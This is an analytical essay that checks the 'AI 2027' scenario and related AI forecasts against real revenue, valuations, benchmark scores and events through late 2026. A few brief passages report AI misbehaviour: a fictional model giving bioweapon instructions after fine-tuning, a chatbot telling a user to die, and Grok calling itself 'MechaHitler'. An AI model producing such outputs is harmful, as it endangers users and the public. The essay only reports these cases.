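In a smaller mismatch, the title of the story's September chapter introduces Agent-4 as "the Superhuman AI Researcher", although the table dates that milestone to August.

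An outside forecasting group, FutureSearch, had four forecasters estimate the first step, and their combined estimate was slower, at 0.55 years, or between six and seven months. The story's five months is between this and the authors' own median. With only four forecasters and a range from zero to 2.1 years, the FutureSearch estimate is compatible with both figures.

The disclaimer about intuitive judgement was posted eight months after the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they relied on judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate takeoff speeds conclusively. The medians therefore summarize what the authors believed. A story that matches them closely is faithful to those beliefs but could still be badly wrong about AI.

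### The time-horizon curve

The AI 2027 website supported the March 2027 date for the superhuman coder with a graph showing AIs' time horizon rising along a curve until they could do very long coding tasks. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the curve because it had made a mistake in generating the original. The new curve is an actual trajectory from a simplified version of the timelines model. The group also added curves for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median dates, which were later than the story's.

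For eight months, anyone who compared new measurements with the published curve was using a line that the model hadn't produced. The date in the story didn't come from the graph, so the mistake didn't affect it, but readers couldn't tell that from the page.

#### Why the shape of the curve matters so much

In the original text, time horizon started at 30 minutes and took four months to double, and each doubling was 15% easier than the one before. If "easier" means that each doubling takes 15% less time, *n* doublings take:

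time in months = 4 × (1 − 0.85ⁿ) / 0.15

A superhuman coder needed a time horizon of slightly more than a year. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about 12 times to grow from 30 minutes to one year. The formula gives 23 months for these doublings, so if they start in April 2025, they finish in March 2027. If every doubling took four months, they would take four years.

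As *n* grows, the formula approaches 4/0.15, or just under 27 months. By then, the time horizon is infinite. Any target, however long the task, falls before that point:

| Starting time horizon | Target | If doublings get 15% shorter | If doublings stay at 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 year | 23 months | 48 months |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 21 months | 40 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 25 months | 65 months |
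| 1 second | 1 year | 26 months | 91 months |

The middle two rows use the targets that the two main forecasters chose. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines forecast with Lifland, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need one of 10 years. These targets reflect very different views of what AIs have to learn, but they lead to dates less than four months apart because each doubling takes less time than the last. Even more strangely, in the last row, an AI that could manage only one-second tasks would be three months behind one that could manage half-hour tasks.

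So on this curve, the date depends almost entirely on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter. The starting point and the target hardly affect it, though they are easier to argue about with evidence.

#### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines forecast that was almost as long as the forecast itself. The code was only about 300 lines, and titotal went through its assumptions one at a time. The main objections were:

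- "Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, so it describes infinitely many curves. The forecasters gave little justification for the one they used.
- They had barely tested the model against past data.
- They set the starting time horizon at exactly 15 minutes in every simulation, although METR's measurements had wide error bars.
- They used the recent doubling time, which might have been a temporary burst, to project a long-term trend.
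- In places the write-up misdescribed the code.

To show that METR's measurements are compatible with very different forecasts, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both curves fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

The forecast had given three reasons for expecting each doubling of AI time horizons to take less time than the last. For people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. AI would speed up AI research. Time horizons had also grown faster since 2024 than before. The AI Futures Project pointed out to a reader that the forecast gave weight to both growth patterns, as titotal acknowledged, with each forecaster putting roughly 40% on the steady exponential. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came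 out, agreed with some of it and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed about the method. In July 2025 the group added a note to the story that revisions had pushed the forecast's median back by a year and a half.

The three reasons are decent evidence that growth could accelerate. None of them supports the 15% figure in particular or shows that doubling times would keep shrinking until the time horizon became infinite, and titotal's criticism is strongest on these two points. The objection about the fixed starting point matters less than it first seems, because the starting point barely affects the result when doubling times shrink.

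Titotal's critique weakens the forecast more than the story. Kokotajlo chose 2027 before the published timelines model existed, so refuting the model removes a later argument for the date but doesn't refute his original reasons, whether or not those were good. The critique also doesn't address the steps after the superhuman coder, since titotal examined only the timelines forecast.

### The release of Agent-3-mini, detail by detail

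The July 2027 chapter is a better test of how the numbers become scenes than a comparison of milestones, which covers only the parts of the story that have a counterpart in the forecast. Rivals start to catch up in that chapter, and OpenBrain responds by launching Agent-3-mini. In a footnote to the PDF edition, the AI Futures Project describes this model as a distilled version of Agent-3, meaning OpenBrain trained a cheaper model to imitate the original.

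The main text of the chapter has about 20 details that someone could check. The labels below are an outside reading and not the authors' own:

| Detail | Label |
|---|---|
| Rivals release AIs close to OpenBrain's "automated coder from January" | Estimated, possible drift |
| Rivals push for regulations to slow OpenBrain | Invented |
| The President's support protects OpenBrain | Invented |
| OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI | Invented |
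| OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July | Invented |
| Agent-3-mini is far better than rivals' AIs | Estimated |
| It is weaker than Agent-3 but 10 times cheaper | Estimated |
| It is better than the typical OpenBrain employee | Estimated |
| Investors put billions into startups that build on existing AIs | Invented |
| Companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers | Estimated |
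| Consultants who help businesses adopt AI do very well | Invented |
| 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure | Invented |
| Outside evaluators get the model a week before release | Invented |
| After fine-tuning, it gives amateurs alarmingly good bioweapon instructions | Invented |
| The government sees a significant chance that terrorists with the model could destroy civilisation | Invented |
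| The model is extremely hard to jailbreak | Invented |
| New apps and business software flood the market | Estimated |
| Polished video games take only a month to make | Estimated |
| 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend | Invented |
| Almost every white-collar profession has several credible startups trying to disrupt it | Invented |

In total, 13 details are invented, 7 are estimated and none are computed. The list leaves out remarks too vague to check, such as one about the AI safety community panicking.

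In AI 2027, the rivals' AIs in July match OpenBrain's January system, which puts the rivals about six months behind. This follows from a judgement stated at the start of the story, that they were three to nine months behind. The story may depart from the forecast where it calls the January system an "automated coder". Both date the superhuman coder to March, and in January OpenBrain had only Agent-2, which was almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments. If "automated coder" means the superhuman coder rather than Agent-2, the date is two months too early.

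In July of AI 2027, OpenBrain releases a weaker model that is ten times cheaper. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at 4 times the ordinary speed in March and 10 times in June. Taking 7 as a rough average, the four months to July contain 28 months of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress halves the cost of a given ability every year, 28 months make it about 5 times cheaper. If it cuts the cost to a third every year, they make it about 13 times cheaper, so 10 is reasonable. But AI 2027 doesn't give this derivation, and some of the saving could come from accepting a weaker model.

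**Better than the typical employee.** Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would take five years of human research to get from an AI equal to the company's median researcher to the superhuman AI researcher, but only about four to get there from the superhuman coder. Agent-3, the story's superhuman coder, is therefore about a year of research past the median researcher when it appears in March, and it keeps improving. A cheaper copy could be quite a lot less capable than Agent-3 and still outperform most of the staff.

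This supports the claim only for AI research, but the chapter's title, "The Cheap Remote Worker", suggests remote work in general. One reader objected that an AI built for research might outperform OpenBrain's employees and still be unable to replace most people in other fields. The authors replied that in other remote jobs Agent-3-mini would more likely perform at or below the median employee's level. That is much weaker than the claim many readers would infer from the title, and the takeoff forecast has no milestone to test it against.

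**Games in a month.** At a superhuman coder's 30-fold speed, a game that would have taken two and a half years takes one month. But the definition of a superhuman coder covers coding for AI research, and games also need art, sound and play-testing. To make a game in a month, AI would have to speed up all of those by about as much as the code.

A stricter reader could count an estimate as invented if the authors state no basis for it. That would reclassify the price, the hiring freeze, the flood of apps and the month-long games, leaving 3 estimated details and 17 invented ones. Either way, the count covers only the July passage, and the result depends on that choice. July is mostly about markets and public opinion, which the forecasts barely cover. The March chapter would show a closer link to the forecasts, because its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 come from the compute forecast.

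The low amount of drift isn't much of an achievement either. Thirteen of the 20 details have nothing in the model to conflict with.

### AI 2040

*AI 2040* needed a different rule for choosing events because it is a recommendation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. The story goes year by year, and more than a dozen supplements give the details. An *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

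Under this rule, the American government's actions in *AI 2040* are recommendations, while other governments' reactions are forecasts. In a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

#### Growth in the 2030s

The slowdown in *AI 2040* applies to AI capabilities, and the economy still grows extremely fast. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. A footnote with the main result of the story's economic model has world GDP growing "roughly 200x orders of magnitude during the 2030s", a misprint that a reader pointed out under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Read literally, that is growth by a factor of 1 followed by 200 zeros. The footnote clearly means about 200 times, because its next sentence has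 the average person's real wealth rising by that much.

Growth of 200 times in ten years averages 70% a year:

| Annual growth | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.3 times |
| 15.4% | 4.2 times |
| 70% | 200 times |
| 85% | 470 times |
| 100% | 1,024 times |

Rodriguez and Cox put growth at about 85% for 2032–33, which is compatible with the decade's total if growth takes a few years to build up. For example, growth of 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 85% in each of the other eight would make the economy about 230 times as large. 80,000 Hours' page for the same interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, mentions GDP potentially doubling every year. Ten years of doubling would give about five times the footnote's total, so that rate can describe only part of the decade.

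In *AI 2027*, the forecasts mostly limit what the plot can do. In *AI 2040*, the plot also limits the model. According to the footnote, growth would be even higher without the limits on AI progress and robot production that governments negotiate. The 200-fold growth is therefore computed from political decisions that were invented for the story. Tighter limits would have produced a smaller number in the same model.

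The claim about average wealth is closer to arithmetic. If output rises 200 times and population hardly changes, output per person also rises about 200 times. The footnote also credits the Citizen's Dividend, a government payment to every American adult, but this payment redistributes money and doesn't raise the average. It affects whether a typical person gets rich or only the owners of AI companies do.

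The dividend grows faster than the economy. An article on the website of the brokerage Webull gives it as $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, with most of the money from compute and robot permits going towards it. The dividend rises 22-fold from 2032 to 2035, while output would rise only 8-fold even if it doubled every year. Unless the American economy grew much faster than that, the dividend's share of it would have to nearly triple. This could happen, since AI's share of labour reaches 85% by 2035 in the story and more of the economy would run on machines that need permits. From 2035 to 2040 the dividend grows by 58% a year, which is slower than the decade's average growth. So the payments aren't a fixed share of output, and checking them would require the permit prices as well as the growth rate.

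#### The employment figure

Like *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* has a panel of indicators beside the text. For 2027, the panel showed an employment rate of 62% and a research speedup of only 1.2. One reader took the employment rate to be 100% minus the unemployment rate, which would have meant that 38% of workers had lost their jobs while AI was barely speeding up research.

The figure was the share of all adults who have jobs, and "all adults" includes students, retired people and anyone else who isn't looking for work. If 65% of adults are in the labour force and 4% of those are unemployed, 62.4% of adults have jobs. The panel therefore showed a normal labour market. The team added an explanation that it doesn't use the unemployment rate because that rate leaves out people who give up looking for work, which would hide some of the jobs lost to AI.

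That is a good reason for the choice, and the indicator suits the story. But the misreading shows how readers can infer from a correct number an event that isn't in the model. A writer who made the same mistake would have put mass unemployment in 2027.

#### Objections from economics and politics

Economists' forecasts are far below the growth in *AI 2040*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year. Even the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues reaches 15.4%.

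Neither figure contradicts the story directly, because both concern the years to 2030 and the explosive growth comes later. The bigger difference is that Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics. In Davidson's growth model, cognitive labour alone can't raise output anywhere near 200-fold, so AIs would also have to build factories, power plants and more robots very quickly. *AI 2040* assumes that they can, and that governments have to restrain them. An economist who doubts that AIs could build so quickly has no reason to accept the story's growth figures, however careful the arithmetic is.

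In a long comment under the announcement, one reader objected to the politics of the story, arguing that it overlooks the obvious possibility that the American government simply takes over the AI companies. In *AI 2040* both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and the reader thought a government takeover would beat all of them because it is simple and the legal powers already exist. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would sign a deal with China and leave the technology in private hands.

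The objection is partly about plausibility, and an implausible event weakens a recommendation less than it weakens a forecast. The authors could answer that America *should* leave the companies private. But a takeover could also change who controls the compute, who pays the permit fees and which limits the two governments accept, and the growth figures depend on those limits.

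## How the narrated events compared with what happened

Nobody can test the politics of *AI 2040* for years, but *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, and its last chapter before the takeoff year covers the present. The AI Futures Project graded the story in February 2026 and again in August.

### The pace of progress

For *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project converted its numerical predictions into a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that the world moved as fast as the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For a test score, the simplest version of the calculation is:

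pace = actual gain / predicted gain

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The best AI had solved 72% of them at the starting point, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%:

pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5/13 ≈ 0.19

AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. Dividing the actual score of 74.5 by the predicted 85 would give 88%, which overstates the progress because AIs could already solve most of the problems when the prediction was made.

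For quantities that multiply, such as a company's value, comparing how long the same growth took makes more sense. OpenAI's valuation took six months or slightly more to rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in October. The story reaches $500 billion in June, after two or three months. Real growth therefore ran at about 30% to 50% of the story's pace, and Lifland later put the group's own figure at 44%.

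The overall result depends on how the graders average these paces. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, which the group summarised as roughly 65%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace, so weighting the predictions equally raised the result. For example, if the compute predictions all had a pace of 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, all had a pace of 50%, the average would be 73% by prediction but 60% by category.

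The AI Futures Project prefers the category average because most of its uncertainty is about what abilities a given amount of compute will produce, not about how much compute there will be. That is a good reason, and the category average is also the less flattering number.

The choice makes a large difference to the dates. The story's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both by the pace gives new dates:

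| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The group expects growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so it used the AI Futures Model to adjust the headline dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

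### The February 2026 results

The authors judged that progress on the story's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its descriptions were on track.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
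| Research speedup | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.17 |
| Compute | Pace of 1 | Mostly on pace |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, still below the mid-2025 prediction. Results on other tests were closer to the predictions. *AI 2027* gives scores for Agent-1, which OpenBrain releases in early 2026: 80% on OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 85% on Cybench (hacking problems) and 1.3 on RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is the standard set by experts). Epoch AI lists the best results at the end of 2025 as 72.6%, 82% and 1.13. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the speed of the model's central curve, but only 0.66 times the speed of the mistaken curve on the website.

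Revenue was ahead of the story and valuation was well behind it. According to Lifland, the two averaged 80% of the story's pace, which implies about 116% for revenue, so the average describes neither well.

The 17% figure for research speedup is easy to misread. Kokotajlo said the speedup had grown about as quickly as expected, but from a lower starting point than the authors had believed. He was replying to a blogger who follows AI forecasts and had first taken the figure to mean that AI was providing only 17% of the predicted help. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the authors thought the speedup was 1.3 in April 2025 and expected 1.6 a year later. If it went from 1.05 to 1.35, it rose by the full 0.3 but ended only 0.05 above the mistaken 1.3, which is 17% of the predicted rise.

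The exception in compute was the size of the largest training run. In the story, OpenBrain has a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had actually trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies rarely disclose these figures. In early 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money prediction market, gave a 28% chance that a real public model had reached 10²⁷ FLOP in time.

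#### The descriptions

In *AI 2027*, companies in mid-2025 advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it also struggled to attract users. In the story, coding agents are starting to transform programming while public attention is elsewhere. By September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The story also has people using agents through Slack or Teams, but its authors conceded that this didn't happen much.

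The story was less accurate about OpenBrain's lead. It puts rivals three to nine months behind, but the authors estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. This error matters more than most of the others because OpenBrain can keep Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself only while nobody else has anything similar. A company with a two-month lead would have much more reason to sell its best AI immediately.

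*AI 2027* says that OpenBrain has a written specification for how its AI should behave, which was hard to get wrong because, as its authors acknowledged, AI companies already had these when the story came out. Other predictions were hard to grade. The story predicts no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the story excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and users had provoked some of this, so the authors left the verdict open. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong made the broader point that graders can check revenue and test scores but cannot confirm that a model is aligned, and can only notice when something goes badly wrong.

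### The August 2026 results

In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. The project had changed its grading since the earlier estimate of 65%, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress had sped up. The group had removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so SWE-bench Verified no longer pulled the average down. It had also started grading the research speedup from public and internal AIs separately.

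Some of the improvement was real. Lifland said that by spring the top AI companies were worth close to the story's April 2026 figure of $1 trillion, and that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction. Lifland relied on private share trading, while a reader who trusted only official valuations put OpenAI at $852 billion.

The authors called the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. In it, OpenBrain uses Agent-1 to speed up its own research, rivals release AIs that match OpenBrain's older public model, and Agent-1 resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

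They considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the story, China's leader commits to an all-out AI effort, and the country's companies begin to pool their research. By the end of the year, over 90% of new chips go to one site. They aren't specialists on China, but thought they would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. Manifold's traders had put the chance of nationalisation in 2026 at 9%.

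Yet the figures in the same chapter were fairly accurate. The story gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power, which the authors still considered reasonable. It puts the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about four months, which the authors thought might be an underestimate.

The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. A survey measure the authors had chosen in advance showed no increase, although AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure.

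### Why events and numbers come apart

Coding agents arrived in 2025, as predicted in the story, but the main coding score rose only a fifth as much as predicted. The story's predictions for China's computing power and technical lag in 2026 were about right, but the predicted nationalisation didn't happen.

A narrated event can happen even if the number behind it was wrong, as long as a wide range of numbers would produce it. Programmers will start handing work to an AI whether it solves 75% or 85% of test problems, particularly if companies market it heavily. The description is also vague, since "beginning to transform" a profession could cover anything from a few enthusiasts to most of the staff. The event is therefore little evidence about the score.

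The nationalisation was an invented detail that depended on one leader's decision. China's leader could have responded to the same computing power and lag by subsidising chip factories instead, so the failed prediction doesn't count against the compute forecast.

But the failure affects later numbers. By February 2027 in the story, the new Chinese site holds 40% of the country's AI computing power, so the leading Chinese company can put a stolen Agent-2 to work quickly. Without the merger, the same theft would help China less, and the American lead that frightens characters in the later chapters would be larger.

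These results also suggest that one number can't describe the pace of the whole story. Stretching the calendar by a third works only if everything is late by the same proportion, but revenue is early, research speedup is late and the nationalisation may never happen. A single pace is a poor guide to when a government will act, though it could still be a decent guide to when AIs will reach a given ability.

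### Authors grading their own story

The *AI 2027* team chose the measures, starting values and averages, and decided which descriptions were close enough to what happened. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical results, which others can check. Their verdicts on descriptions are harder to check because the team used no scoring rule, only phrases such as "seems fairly accurate". One reader complained that the story has companies update their models "frequently" without specifying how often.

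There is little sign that the authors skewed the numbers in their own favour. They preferred the harsher average in February, and they graded research speedup against their original estimate, although a revised one would have given a much better result. Any generous judgements are more likely to be in the descriptions. When readers argued about the mid-2025 chapter that July, one considered every prediction in it correct but acknowledged that the claims were weak or ambiguous.

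The blogger who misread the 17% also made a stronger criticism, that research speedup matters more than anything else in the story. The takeoff happens because AI accelerates its own development, and data centres and test scores could stay on schedule even if it didn't. Lifland agreed that the measure was worth raising but noted that nobody can observe it directly, unlike the others. Both points are fair, so the evidence is weakest for the number that matters most to the story.

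Another reader argued that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI then quickly takes over most office work. Being right about the first doesn't make the second likely. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could have predicted most of 2025 and 2026 just as well, so those years are weak evidence for one view over the other. Lifland expects useful evidence to appear before any takeoff, though it may need careful interpretation. The authors guessed in February that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be very confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

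### The predictions for late 2026

The chapter for late 2026 is called "AI Takes Some Jobs". By early December, its main predictions stood as follows:

| Prediction | Early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion | About $81 billion at the end of October | Ahead |
| Leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | About $2.2 trillion | Slightly behind |
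| It is one of the world's most valuable companies | Seventh on its first day of trading | Correct |
| Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers | No agreed measure | Too vague to grade |
| 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington | A rally in San Francisco | Not confirmed |

#### Revenue

The leading company turned out to be Anthropic, which reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is 47% above the prediction, two months before the predicted date.

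The story and its supplements give different revenue figures for 2026. The panel beside the chapter shows $35 billion, and Dean forecast $45 billion for the calendar year. The $55 billion figure is annualised, meaning that it scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it exceeds the calendar-year total when a company is growing. Anthropic is on course to beat all three. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*), which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. To reach $45 billion for the year, the first and fourth quarters together need to add only $16.6 billion, less than the third quarter alone.

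In February the authors had used OpenAI as the leading company. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. If the authors had named OpenAI instead of inventing OpenBrain, their prediction would have been slightly too high. Switching companies is fair because OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads, but it also makes the prediction easier to meet, since any of several companies could meet it.

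OpenAI's reported annualized revenue had changed a lot by the time anyone could use it for grading. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the earlier figure of roughly $70 billion was $20 billion too high. The earlier figure would have put OpenAI well above the $55 billion mark.

Dean expected revenue to grow because companies would pay for "drop-in remote workers", AIs that can take over a remote employee's job with little adjustment. Landymore attributes Anthropic's success partly to its strength among business customers, which fits Dean's expectation that sales would shift towards companies. But revenue alone doesn't show whether the AIs are replacing employees.

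#### Valuation

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record amount for an IPO, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* that its value briefly passed $2 trillion that day. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at $1.8 trillion including shares that employees and others have the right to receive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the shares were about 45% above the offer price by 4 December. That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

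The grade depends on the day and on the method. Measured from $300 billion in April 2025, the first-day close covers 68% of the predicted rise in dollars. For something that grows by multiplication, it's better to compare logarithms:

pace = ln(1.8/0.3) / ln(2.5/0.3) ≈ 0.85

Using the December price gives a pace of about 0.95. The prediction is also uncertain, because Lifland later read the story as showing $3 trillion for December 2026, which would lower the pace to 0.87.

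The description was more accurate than the number, since a company ranked seventh in the world is easily "one of the most valuable companies". But the chapter doesn't include a share offering, which was one of the biggest events of the year for a leading AI company. A model of revenue and compute wouldn't have predicted one, because a company can reach the same value while staying private.

#### Jobs and protests

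In the story, AIs can do everything that a computer science degree teaches, and the market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a fortune. When Manifold's traders began betting on the claim about the degree, one of them asked why it wasn't already true. The market's creator decided that the claim would count as true only if there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. Traders put the chance at 48%, which depended as much on that definition as on AI. Exam results would be enough to test the original wording, but they wouldn't show whether a student could do the job.

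"Turmoil" is an even vaguer term. Job postings in occupations exposed to AI had been falling since 2022, so a writer in 2025 could have predicted trouble for junior programmers by extending that decline. National counts of layoffs attributed to AI don't show whether junior programmers faced turmoil, because they cover many occupations and leave out people who were never hired.

The story specifies a protest of 10,000 people in a particular city, so it should be easy to check. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes protesters gathering outside a technology conference on 17 September. This confirms some organised opposition to AI, but the rally was in a different city from the one in the story, and the report doesn't establish that 10,000 people attended.

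### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which covered the following five years. Its reputation helped *AI 2027* find readers. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists three errors:

| Event | In the 2021 story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Late 2022 |
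| AI beats people at the negotiation game Diplomacy | 2025 | Late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda increases | By 2026 | Didn't happen as predicted |

This blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the praise isn't independent. Kokotajlo later agreed that AI propaganda had been less effective than he had feared.

The post suggests that the 2021 story was good at picking which events would happen but less good at dating them. Export controls came more than a year before the story's date and the Diplomacy result at least two years before, whereas *AI 2027* has mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo's record therefore shows no steady bias that a reader could correct for. No single pace would fit the 2021 story either, since speeding up its calendar would bring the export controls and Diplomacy closer to their true dates but make the predicted propaganda,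 which hasn't appeared, even more overdue.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied more directly on effective compute. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he estimated that more computing power and better algorithms would each multiply effective compute by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) a year. Together they would multiply it by about ten every year, or 10,000 in four years.

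Aschenbrenner argued that a similar increase had taken AI from roughly the level of a preschool child with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. Another jump of that size by 2027 should produce something like an expert. With memory, tools and the ability to work on a project for weeks, the chatbot would become a drop-in remote worker.

Only the factor of 10,000 is calculated. Matching it to a stage of human education is a judgement, and the memory and tools come from outside the compute trend. The remote worker is therefore an estimated detail, and the prediction could be wrong even if effective compute grew exactly as expected.

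So far the compute forecast has done well. Nathan Delisle's audit in June 2025 found the overall trend roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below it. With compute growing tenfold a year, that is an error of up to about six months either way. The forecast's guess about the pace of algorithmic progress was especially good. Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors framework had used about 30% a year, but Alexander later put the true figure at about 200%, a tripling each year. Over four years, that difference compounds to a factor of 81 instead of 2.9.

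A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade:

- The growth of effective compute, investment in AI and performance on knowledge work were on track, with investment ahead of the forecast.
- The prediction that freely available models would fade was wrong, since the best of them were only three to six months behind the leaders.
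- AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 was still open, as was an American government AGI project.

A reader disputed the verdict on free models, arguing that the leaders still had a clear advantage. The scorecard's author replied that "fade" was wrong in its ordinary sense, even if it remained open whether the leaders can protect their advantage. The essays' argument for guarding AI secrets depends on whether they can, which the growth of effective compute doesn't show.

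The scorecard didn't count AI revenue as a success, because revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year in Aschenbrenner's sketch. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached a combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion, though neither has reached $100 billion alone.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

A survey can show whether other forecasters made the same errors as *AI 2027*. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the survey represents people who already took fast AI progress seriously.

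They did well on most of the tests. Applying the pace calculation from the *AI 2027* grading to the median forecasts gives the last column:

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

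The respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting score to 71.7% by the time some of them answered, and using that figure lowers the pace from 0.78 to 0.56. Epoch AI found it puzzling that scores stopped near 80%, because the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems. *AI 2027*'s most visible miss on a test was therefore a common mistake, and may have been partly bad luck.

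The largest forecasting error, on Cybench, came partly from misjudging which scores AI developers would publish. Many respondents thought developers wouldn't want to publish high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny. Others didn't extend the existing trend.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as well as those who expected it later. Apparently, people can predict test scores accurately and still disagree widely about what the scores lead to.

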